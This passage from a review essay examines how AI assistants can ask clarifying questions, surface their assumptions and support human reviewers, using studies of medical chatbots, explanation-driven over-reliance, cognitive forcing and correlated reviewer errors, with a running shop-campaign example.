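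A clarifying question can also ask the user to solve the problem they brought to the assistant. One of the prompts in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) tells a model to ask only if users can resolve the issue by saying what they mean, without knowing the answer themselves. If the shop ran two campaigns in July, the assistant can reasonably ask which one the owner means, but it should not ask whether the emails or the season caused the rise, because the owner came to find that out.

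### Facts that users don't know to mention

Users often have a relevant fact but do not realise it matters. An Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (preprint 2025, *Nature Medicine* 2026), suggests how serious the consequences can be. The study involved 1,298 members of the public, ten medical scenarios and three language models, according to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, since revised).

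*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that models working alone from the written scenarios identified the medical condition 94.9% of the time. When members of the public described the scenarios to the models, the figure fell to 34.5%. Participants with AI were no better than a control group at deciding what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home, and were worse at identifying relevant conditions.

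The statistics blog StatsChat (2026) recounts an example from the study. The scenario, based on a case of bleeding around the brain, described a severe, sudden headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One participant stressed how suddenly the headache had started, and the chatbot correctly advised calling an ambulance. Another left that out, and the chatbot suggested it was a migraine or tension headache and advised resting in a dark room.

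The second participant had read that the headache was sudden, so the chatbot could have learned this by asking "Did it come on suddenly?" In a case like this, the user can almost certainly answer, and asking may save a life. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) likewise argues that chatbots need to ask for information patients may not know is relevant.

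Bean and colleagues also found that participants had difficulty using the models' suggestions, a problem that better questions would not fix. The participants were acting out a script, whereas someone with a real headache of this kind might mention its suddenness first.

### When the AI leads the conversation

Later trials tested whether having the AI ask more questions helps. The largest, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 13,917 users of a Fitbit app to one of five chatbots that discussed their symptoms. One chatbot let users lead the conversation. Two used the standard questions that doctors learn to ask; one followed a fixed list, and the other could skip irrelevant questions. The last two chose their own questions.

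Breda and colleagues compared the chatbots' suggestions with the diagnoses participants said a clinician had given them. They counted a chatbot as right if its five suggestions included that diagnosis. The four that led the interview were 27.57% more accurate, on average, than the one that let users lead. The two that asked standard questions were right 77.5% of the time, and the two that chose their own questions were right 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

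A workflow may therefore not need an AI that invents its own questions. For a common analysis, such as whether a campaign paid off, a specialist could write a short list that covers many of the questions needed. But medicine has had a long time to refine its standard questions, and a new list for sales analysis might be worse. The trial also measured the accuracy of the AI's list, not what people believed or did after reading it, and only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis.

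*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 adults who were preparing for a doctor's appointment. Some used an ordinary chatbot, and others used a structured one that gathered background first and then worked through what to expect and what to ask the doctor. Afterwards, 73.8% of those with the structured chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those with the ordinary one. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the ordinary ones.

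Users abandoned the structured chatbot about as often as the ordinary one (about 42% and 41% of conversations). But the two chatbots differed in several ways, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the structured chatbot's questions. Users' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings, so users may feel well prepared when they are not.

People also have to notice a question before they can answer it. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes several small studies of people asking AI about their own health. When a chatbot asked questions for at least four turns before answering, all ten participants replied, and eight preferred this to an immediate answer. When another version placed its questions inside long answers, only one participant in ten answered any directly. One participant explained that the reply "just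 ends with some rhetorical questions to consider".

The researchers then put the questions in the main conversation and the AI's best answer so far in a separate column. In a randomised comparison, 130 people found this version more helpful and better tailored to them than an ordinary chatbot, but they had no clear preference about which to use in future. The comparison measured satisfaction and did not check whether the answers were right. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, gives an example of why the placement of a question can matter for safety. A dizzy user receives a long reply full of self-care tips and emergency warnings, and the question that should decide what happens next comes last.

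### Why models answer instead of asking

Language models rarely ask questions unless someone tells them to. Zhang and colleagues took complete requests from a commercial AI assistant and removed information from them. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article". They gave 250 of these very vague requests to seven models. GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 10.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.6%. The four open models asked between 1.2% and 3.6% of the time.

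It is sometimes reasonable for an assistant to answer without asking a clarifying question. If it summarises an article when the user wanted a translation, the user will notice at once and can ask again. A question adds little value when mistakes are this obvious and easy to fix. But models may also skip questions in analyses where mistakes are serious and hard to notice.

Models likely ask few clarifying questions in part because of how developers train them. In a common method, people rate a model's replies, and the model learns to write replies that earn high ratings. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) points out that these ratings usually cover only the next reply, and a question can look unhelpful beside a full answer. The invented scores below show the effect.

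| Assistant's next reply | Score for that reply | Score for the final report |
|---|---|---|
| "The campaign added 300 orders." | 8 | 3 |
| "Is July usually busier than June?" | 5 | 9 |

A model trained on the first column learns to answer, while one trained on the second learns to ask clarifying questions. The final report has to be scored by someone who knows the right answer, because a rater who knows nothing about the shop might give the confident wrong report an 8 too.

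Models may also lack skill at choosing questions. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems with one missing fact and a list of questions to choose from. In the simplest kind, Janet has some eggs and eats one, and the model has to ask how many she started with. The best models of the time scored over 80% on school mathematics but only 40–50% on harder logic and planning problems. They sometimes failed to pick the right question for problems they could solve when given every fact. Developers have since released much stronger models, but the result shows that solving a problem and spotting what is missing from it are partly separate skills.

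### Training models to ask

CollabLLM trains a model on the likely outcome of a whole conversation:

1. The model writes several possible replies to a request.
2. For each reply, another language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns.
3. A program scores each conversation on how good the final result is, how engaging the exchange was and how much text the user had to deal with.
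4. Training makes the model more likely to write the replies that led to high scores.

Wu and colleagues found that a small model trained this way solved as much as 16.5% of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 12.5% for the same model told to ask questions. When 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, those using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time. But writers generally know what tone or content they want, which makes this setting easier than one where users must supply facts about an unfamiliar analysis.

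Zhang and colleagues developed a method that scores each question separately, based on the information it obtains immediately and the likely quality of the final answer that follows. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3.5-27B, asked a question before answering.

| Version of the model | Goal unclear | Goal unclear and details missing | Request complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
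| Told to ask when needed | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained with the new method | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Telling the model to ask clarifying questions made it ask more often, whether or not anything was missing from the request. Wagner found a similar effect when he told small models to challenge false premises. Training taught the model to distinguish vague requests from complete ones, but it worked less well on unfamiliar material. On a separate set of ambiguous factual questions, the trained model asked for clarification only 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%.

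Two other papers extend the idea. *When and What to Ask* (2026) adds misleading claims to some training requests, so the model learns to correct them as well as ask for missing facts. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains models on questions about tables and text passages, with up to three clarifying questions for each.

Most of this work relies on simulated users who have the complete request. Zhang and colleagues' simulated user supplies any missing detail the model asks for, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably makes their results an upper bound. In the value calculation, the chance that such a user can settle the matter is nearly 1. A model trained on these users may learn to ask about seasonality without learning to word the question clearly, because the simulated owner always understands it.

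### What developers tell their models to do

Developers' published rules allow both asking and assuming. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, written for an earlier model, suggests telling the model to point out any ambiguity in a request, then either ask one to three precise questions or present two or three plausible interpretations. The second option suits non-experts well. The assistant could reply that the campaign made $1,000 if July is normally like June, and lost $1,800 if July normally brings about 1,280 orders. An owner who would struggle to answer an open question may recognise which of these fits the shop.

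OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The 2025 version included the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as thezvi notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The rule was a guideline, which developers and users can override. In *our approach to the model spec*, a March 2026 post, OpenAI leans further towards assuming for agents that work with little supervision. It expects them to fill in missing details themselves while keeping side effects under control.

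Controlling an agent's side effects helps prevent unwanted file deletions and emails. It protects less against flawed premises, because a report based on the assumption that July would have matched June has no side effects until the owner acts on it.

Some research agents ask a few questions before a long search, and some coding agents present a plan for approval before they change anything. Both make sense by the value calculation because a wrong assumption at the start can waste the whole run. But a plan usually lists methods and leaves out the assumptions behind them. "Compare July with June" may look fine to an owner who would have objected to "Assume July is normally no busier than June". Ma and colleagues' participants noticed more flaws in a plan than in the finished notebook, but still missed most of them.

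### How clarifying questions go wrong

An assistant can ask too many questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that success levelled off as models asked more, while the share of answerable questions fell. One remedy, based on the value calculation, is to ask the most valuable question first and then recalculate, because the first answer may make the other questions unnecessary, as in the premise check on the July campaign.

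A clarifying question may also introduce a premise. "Which part of the email do you think raised sales most?" assumes that the email raised sales, and an owner who answers "the subject line" has accepted that without considering it. "Should I compare July with May or June?" implies that one of those months is a suitable comparison. Users sometimes object, as when Sayres and colleagues saw participants correct the chatbot because its questions seemed to rest on something inaccurate about them. People can do that when the mistake concerns their own age or symptoms, but few shop owners would reject both months and propose last July instead. The chatbot could avoid the problem by asking, "In past years, was July busier than June, quieter or about the same?"

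Suggested answers carry a similar risk. An assistant might write, "I'll assume July would have been like June. OK?" Agreeing takes one click. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", which suggests that many users would agree without thinking. If 60% of owners who know better click "OK" anyway, the chance that the question settles the matter falls from 0.8 to 0.32, and the question's value falls from $412 to about $153.

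The click can also mislead later readers of the report if the June assumption appears as "confirmed by the owner". A workflow can prevent this by recording whether the user supplied a figure, answered from memory, accepted the AI's suggestion or did not know. Only the first two responses add evidence about what July is normally like.

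## Showing the assumptions and making the user judge them

When an assistant has neither last July's figures nor an answer from the owner, it has to assume something about an ordinary July, but it can state that assumption. If it writes "This result assumes that July would have matched June," the owner no longer has to think of the flawed premise unaided. Because users can easily skip a sentence, some designs withhold the result until the user has responded to the assumption. Both approaches have had mixed results in tests, and much depends on exactly what the user sees and has to do.

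### Separate steps and alternatives

After their survey of ten marketing and sales staff, Virk and Liu ran a second one with 18 new participants to test two possible reasons why the first group had missed so much. The AI's choices may have been hard to pick out from paragraphs of prose, or people may have seen the choices but been unable to think of alternatives. The second survey therefore presented every analysis as separate steps. Half of the analyses each person read also listed two alternatives for each step, with pros and cons.

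Separating the steps made a substantial difference with only one flaw, where the AI had again tested a single price when the question gave a range.

| How the analysis appeared | Noticed that the AI had tested only one price |
|---|---|
| Plain text (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

These groups are so small that a gap as wide as the one between eight and four would appear about 13% of the time even if the alternatives had no effect. The AI also wrote new analyses for the second survey, so the layout may not be the only change after the first row.

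Across the survey, people shown alternatives found more flaws in four of the eight analyses and fewer in three. Virk and Liu think the alternatives hindered people on those three because they were technical while the actual flaws were simple. For example, one analysis gave a sales model's error as a "mean squared error" of about 134 million, a figure that would mean very little to a marketing manager. One of the alternatives was R-squared, a score from 0% to 100%, with a note that it was more intuitive. The note nearly described the flaw, yet people found more flaws in this analysis without the alternatives.

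In the four analyses where alternatives helped, the flaws people found had little to do with the alternatives. Seeing that the AI could have done something else may have made people think harder. Most of those analyses answered open questions, such as why sales peaked on certain dates, where the best objection is often that the analysis left something out. Virk and Liu treat this as early evidence, because the sample was small and it is unclear how the alternatives helped. They also found that only some participants recognised a better alternative when they saw one, and that neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained the difference.

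The reader probably has to be able to judge an alternative for it to be useful. The shop owner could judge "compare this July's rise with last July's" but could do little with "fit a seasonal time-series model", although both address the same problem.

### Linking a figure to the steps behind it

A reader may also want to know where a particular number came from. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that explains the steps behind a figure in plain language when the user hovers over it. In their example, the chatbot analyzes an online shop's mobile visitors from South Africa and reports that 31.3% of users give up between adding something to a cart and checking out. Hovering over the figure shows that 67.3% of all these visitors added something to a cart and 36% reached the checkout, so the 31.3% is a share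 of all visitors. Among those who added something to a cart, about 47% gave up, which a manager might consider a much more urgent problem.

Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each, comparing this display with program code and with no explanation. When every claim was correct, people rated the claims as more accurate with the display than with no explanation. When some claims contained planted errors, people rated the wrong ones as less accurate with the display than with either code or no explanation. A good design should, as here, raise trust in correct claims and lower it in wrong ones.

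In the shop report, hovering over "300 orders" would show "1,300 orders in July minus 1,000 in June". This is an improvement because it reveals the hidden comparison. But both numbers and the subtraction are correct, so the owner still has to realise that June is the wrong month to subtract.

Showing users an agent's steps can also bring only modest gains. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested an agent whose steps users could inspect and redirect. The 16 participants found an average of 2.12 problems per session with this agent, compared with 1.75 with an ordinary one. They completed about the same share of tasks correctly with both (53% and 50%).

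Users may leave a doubtful assumption alone even when they see it. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that watches a data-science agent and attaches warnings to suspicious steps. Unverified assumptions about the structure or meaning of the data made up 56% of the agent's mistakes. Yet users asked for only two revisions in response to warnings that called for knowledge of the data or the subject, compared with seven for warnings about how the agent had tested its model. The testing problems had an obvious fix, such as using several splits of the data instead of one.

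Suggested fixes also helped in another comparison. Five people using MUSE, which suggests fixes beside each warning, resolved 2.8 warnings on average, while five others who got similar warnings without the suggestions resolved 0.8. Chen and colleagues caution that handing decisions to users can shift responsibility onto people with limited knowledge. They recommend telling the user why the agent proposes a step, which data it affects and how the choice could change the result.

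### Explanations can make wrong answers more convincing

Showing users more does not always help them catch flaws. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices who made charts with ChatGPT often trusted a chart because it looked clear, even when it had design flaws they did not recognise. The researchers saw only three attempts to verify the data behind a chart.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured how explanations and sources affect trust. Its 308 participants each saw eight hard yes-or-no or either-or questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some came with a paragraph of supporting detail as an explanation, and some with links to three real and mostly accurate sources.

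| What came with the answer | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but adding an explanation undid most of the protection. (In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

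Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When people clicked, they rejected 37% of the wrong answers, compared with 24% when they had links but didn't click. Those who clicked may already have been more careful, and they still accepted most of the wrong answers.

The best display depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved as they did in this experiment, showing sources alone would lead to more correct final answers than showing explanations and sources if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would be correct about 74% of the time with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. A company with such an AI that measured only overall accuracy would therefore keep the explanations, even though its users would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

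Some explanations contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The shop report has no such contradiction, but a designer can create one by printing last July's order count next to the assumption that July matches June.

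*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who could not easily check an AI's answers themselves. High-school graduates judged the AI's solutions to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person saw four right and four wrong answers.

| What came with the answer | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers |
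|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides, and they still accepted more right answers than with no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance. The one-sided argument was the most popular. In 83% of cases, people said it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument afterwards.

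Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest when people saw an answer with no explanation (47.3%), compared with 43.9% when they saw a one-sided argument. One-sided arguments led people to accept more wrong answers than answers alone did, but also many more right ones. The study therefore offers clearer support for giving both sides than for giving no explanation.

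In five earlier experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about protecting users from manipulative chatbots. An explanation of the July report would meet that condition if it told the owner to find two old order counts, but probably not if it consisted of three paragraphs on baselines.

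### Verification buttons

If users rarely check on their own, an interface can show them a button for checking. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment at Penn State by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. They told 477 people that they were testing a new health assistant, which then gave them false information, in one case that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the assistant more credible when it wrote conversationally.

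One study compared four designs: no way to verify an AI's reply, a small icon warning that the reply might be wrong, an optional button that checked it against evidence, and a button that people had to click before going on. The icon did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it.

People who choose to click may already be suspicious, so the optional button alone can't show that checking caused the drop in trust. The assistant also gave everyone false information, so we don't know whether the buttons would have made people doubt good advice. Flawed premises are harder to check this way because the button needs evidence to check against. Published research can settle the claim about ginger, but it can't show how many orders one shop would have had in July without its emails. The owner has to supply that, which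 is a reason to have the button open a question instead of a verdict.

### Making the user commit to a judgement

Cognitive forcing began in medicine and aviation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) give early examples such as checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that made doctors name another possible diagnosis before settling on one. These interruptions are meant to break the habit of accepting the first plausible answer.

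Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in a 2021 paper, *To Trust or to Think*. Their designs delayed information or had people commit to a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the ones that worked best. A builder who uses the most effective designs therefore risks customers switching off or abandoning the tool.

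Later results have been less consistent. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations, some of which were biased. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias's influence, particularly among people who scored low on *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Some people may not use a forced pause to think, and others may lack the knowledge to use it well.

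### Questions about the AI's plan

The early experiments mostly concerned single recommendations, but an AI agent's plan has many steps, any of which may rest on a bad assumption. Ghosh and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems tested forcing questions about such plans with 214 people. Each person reviewed five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, for which an AI had produced a plan and a draft. Three of the five plans had a planted error that carried over into the draft.

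| Group | People | What they did before giving feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 60 | Clicked "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Chose at least one step and said what the AI had assumed |
| What-if | 50 | Chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed |
| Both | 59 | Answered the assumption questions, then the what-if questions |

People could answer the assumption questions by picking from suggested answers or writing their own. In a separate set of 12 interviews, one participant had skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking it. The assumption question prompted this person to return to a step in the plan, where it became clear that the AI had assumed access to information it did not have.

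Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference between the assumptions group and the group with no questions was not. The experiment therefore shows that assumptions questions worked better than what-if questions, but not whether either works better than a "Proceed" button. The reported statistics imply that the gap between the two question groups was at most about 20 percentage points. The statistical test also treated each person's answers as independent, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

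The paper's appendix reports a second statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks. In this model, accuracy was 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the group with no questions, and it was higher on the faulty plans than on the sound ones. Both patterns are the reverse of the main results. They would make sense if the model had accidentally predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones, in which case its results would favour the assumption questions. If it did not, the questions may have done harm. Either way, the study is a weak basis for adding such questions to a product.

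People did not report noticeably more overall effort when given the questions. They found the assumption questions less mentally demanding than the combined set, but rated the combined set as more helpful than either kind alone. The combined set did not significantly reduce over-reliance, so a builder who relied on user ratings would have chosen the longer version for no measurable benefit.

The assumption questions may have had an advantage because people only had to recognise something already in the plan, while the what-if questions made them imagine a change and work out its effects on later steps. Software can work out those effects. For example, the assistant can calculate that the campaign loses money if an ordinary July brings more than 1,100 orders, then ask the owner only whether that many orders is likely, instead of asking what would happen if July were normally busier than June.

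These results come from writing tasks, and Ghosh and colleagues say the findings may not carry over directly to data analysis. The method can also miss omissions, because each assumption question concerns a step in the plan. One of the planted errors was a missing step, which people cannot select.

Some earlier work dealt with data. *AI Watchdog* reports that people could check and steer an analysis better when the AI split it into smaller goals and assumptions they could edit. But Law and colleagues point out that the system was meant for people proficient in programming.

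### Matching the help to the user's knowledge

The same question can be an insult to one user and a mystery to another. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, propose that an assistant keep a profile of what each user can reliably evaluate. The profile sorts subjects into three kinds:

- In **strong** subjects, the assistant answers directly and seldom interrupts.
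- In **weak** subjects, it states its uncertainty and warns users that they may be unable to judge the answer.
- In **mixed** subjects, where the user knows something but not enough, it decides by looking at the request itself.

Yang and Ma worry most about the mixed subjects, because a professional may feel comfortable with them without being able to spot a bad argument. They object that cognitive forcing and similar prompts to reflect assume that people know when a subject is beyond their expertise, and those who don't know will see no reason to slow down.

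The objection applies most clearly to optional tools, such as a verification button that only suspicious people click. A compulsory question appears whether or not the user feels uncertain, but an overconfident user can still give a quick wrong answer instead of "I don't know". The proposal has a similar weakness. If users fill in the profile themselves, the assistant will rely on their misjudgements, although Yang and Ma want it to look for signs in a request that contradict the profile.

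The paper does not test the proposal on people. Its experiment gave four language models multiple-choice exam questions with invented user profiles and recorded when the models added warnings. The model in the main test added warnings to 1 of 30 computing questions when the profile described a language-technology specialist, and to all 30 when it described a literature professor. This shows that a model can follow such a profile, but not that the warnings help anyone catch an error.

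The results for mixed subjects are less reassuring. For the specialist, the model added warnings to 22 of 30 psychology questions but only 1 of 30 in econometrics, the statistics of economic data. Yang and Ma interpret this as sensitivity to how closely a question matches the user's background. But they classed econometrics as mixed because it needs reasoning about causes that technical training does not supply. The model may therefore have left out warnings in the kind of subject where a confident specialist most needs them.

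Different users may need different help. In the entrance-exam study, people who said they already knew how to solve a problem judged the AI's answer correctly 80% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 61.5% of the time when they also saw arguments for and against it. For problems they could not solve, they were correct 46.7% of the time with the answer alone and 56.7% with the arguments. The first comparison is uncertain because few of the judgements concerned problems that people knew how to solve, but a well-argued case for the wrong side could plausibly mislead some people who would otherwise have been right.

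A profile with one entry for "business analysis" would be too coarse for the shop owner, because it would hide the difference between knowing the shop and knowing how to estimate causes.

### An assumption list for the July campaign

Suppose again that the assistant has only this year's sales. (If it had last year's too, it should check the June assumption itself.) Before showing any result, it could ask, "How many orders would you have expected this July without the emails?" The owner types a number or chooses "I don't know". The question leaves out June's 1,000 orders because the owner might simply adopt a figure already on the screen.

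The report then opens with its assumptions. Each row below takes the other three assumptions as true.

| What this result assumes | What changes if it is false | What you can look up |
|---|---|---|
| Without the emails, July would have brought 1,000 orders, the same as June. | Every 100 orders above that take $1,000 off the result. Above 1,100, the campaign lost money. | Your June and July orders from last year |
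| Each extra order earned the usual $10 profit. | If the emails offered $4 off, the 300 extra orders earned $1,800 and the campaign lost $200. | The offer in the emails |
| The campaign cost $2,000 in total. | If you also spent 20 hours on it, at $30 an hour, the gain falls from $1,000 to $400. | Your calendar and any unpaid invoices |
| The extra customers would not have ordered in August anyway. | If 100 of them just ordered early, the gain disappears. | August's orders, once the month is over |

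The middle column shows what changes if an assumption is wrong, so the owner doesn't have to work it out. The last column gives them a way to act on a doubt, which many of the warnings in the MUSE study apparently lacked. The first row is at the top because an error there is both likely and expensive. If the owner finds last year's figures and enters them, the reported gain turns into a loss.

An assistant could also produce a list like this one:

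1. The estimate assumes no unobserved confounding.
2. The model includes no seasonal adjustment.
3. The pre-campaign period contains a single observation.
4. Monthly order counts may be autocorrelated.
5. The counterfactual assumes a constant baseline.
6. Treatment effects may vary across customer segments.
7. The analysis ignores intertemporal substitution.
8. The calculation treats the profit margin as fixed.
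9. The attribution window is one calendar month.
10. The point estimate has no confidence interval.

Every item is accurate, and a statistician might prefer this version. It covers three of the four problems in the table. Items 1, 2 and 5 concern the June assumption, item 7 concerns August, and item 8 would include a discount. But the owner cannot tell that three of the ten items describe the same problem, that this problem could reverse the result, or that an old sales record would do much to settle it. The list may also make the report look more rigorous and so discourage further questions.

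The short list contains only the assumptions that the assistant noticed, so it should end with an open question, such as "Did anything else unusual happen in June or July?" The owner could then mention that a competitor was closed. Some owners will skip the first row or not know the answer. For them, the report should not lead with a gain of $1,000. Its headline could be that the campaign made money only if an ordinary July brings fewer than 1,100 orders.

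## Adding a second reviewer, human or AI

An owner who doesn't know what a normal July looks like can show the report to someone else, such as an accountant, a friend with a similar shop or a second AI. This helps only if the second reviewer notices flaws the owner misses. If both habitually compare each month with the one before, the second reviewer will approve the comparison with June for the same reason the owner did.

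If two reviewers check the same 100 flawed reports and each misses 40, the number that both miss depends on how much their misses overlap.

| Overlap between their misses | Correlation | Flawed reports both miss | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 40 | 60% |
| Partial | 0.5 | 28 | 72% |
| No more than chance would produce | 0 | 16 | 84% |
| None | −0.67 | 0 | 100% |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the reviewers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the flaws, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then

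share that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In their example, two reviewers wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. Both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are unrelated, and 5% of the time if their errors overlap as much as possible. Two pairs of reviewers with the same individual error rates can therefore differ tenfold in how many false claims both reviewers accept.

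Overlap between reviewers does reduce false alarms. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags 20 of 100 sound reports, and the owner stops a report whenever either reviewer objects. The owner then stops 20 sound reports if the reviewers flag the same ones, and 40 if they flag different ones.

### People and AI make different mistakes

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between people and AI. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. They chose question sets that both people and AI often get wrong, and combined three people's answers by vote.

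Working separately, the groups of three people answered 62.5% of questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65.3% correctly. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which answer to trust would have been right on 78.0%.

A second AI helped less than a person did. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and those of Google's Gemini. On seven of the eight question sets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate overall than either model. With these correlations, a person and an AI would together miss about 26 flawed reports in the invented example above, and two AIs would miss about 30.

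### What AI help does to human reviewers

Shi and colleagues also tested whether AI could help people with these questions. They used two methods:

- **Candidate answers.** Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short justification. The person saw them in random order, without Sonnet's confidence in each, and picked one.
- **Subtasks.** Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered each several times to estimate its own confidence. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which the person could edit, and left the rest to the person. Gemini then split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the person to review.

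| Questions | People alone | With candidate answers (Sonnet) | With subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% right | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Those Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Those Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

A second reviewer is there to correct the AI's mistakes, but people with help corrected far fewer of them than people without it. Overall accuracy barely changed because people with help did better on questions the AI got right, by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points.

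The researchers caution that these comparisons are observational. They recruited people for each condition in separate rounds, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each method also used a different model, so it is impossible to say whether the method or the model mattered more.

People's behaviour during the tasks suggests they relied on the AI. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate answer was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on one question set and 16% on another. On a set of cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so most people had nothing left to answer.

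In one case, the help seems to have introduced a flawed premise. People had to choose the better of two AI replies to a question about music and hormones, and one reply ended by mentioning a film the user had watched. Both assistants counted this against the reply because the text on the screen didn't mention a film. But the earlier conversation wasn't shown, and the original user had preferred that reply. All three people without help also chose it, while all six with help chose the other one.

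### When a reviewer has already seen the answer

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, could explain why second opinions fail when the reviewer starts from the AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with people who knew that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

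In the first, 192 people each answered four hard two-choice questions on medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question, discussed it with an older OpenAI model, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's initial answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion.

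People were right 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% afterwards, but accepting the model's initial answers would have given 75%. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but it did help on questions where the model's initial answer was wrong, which are the ones that matter for catching flaws. That result came from an exploratory analysis and needs replication, although the findings of Palod and colleagues' entrance-exam study were consistent with it.

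The researchers read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer despite the model's wrong one. In 20 of them, the model had changed its answer and argued for the right one. In 40, people had gotten the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways, or both. Cross-examination can therefore work, but people can't find contradictions if the model is consistently wrong. An AI that treats June as the right comparison may give the same justification every time.

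The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 answers from GPT-4, three-quarters of which were correct, and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model. The list did not help. People who had it judged correctly 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested lines of research were likely to be useful.

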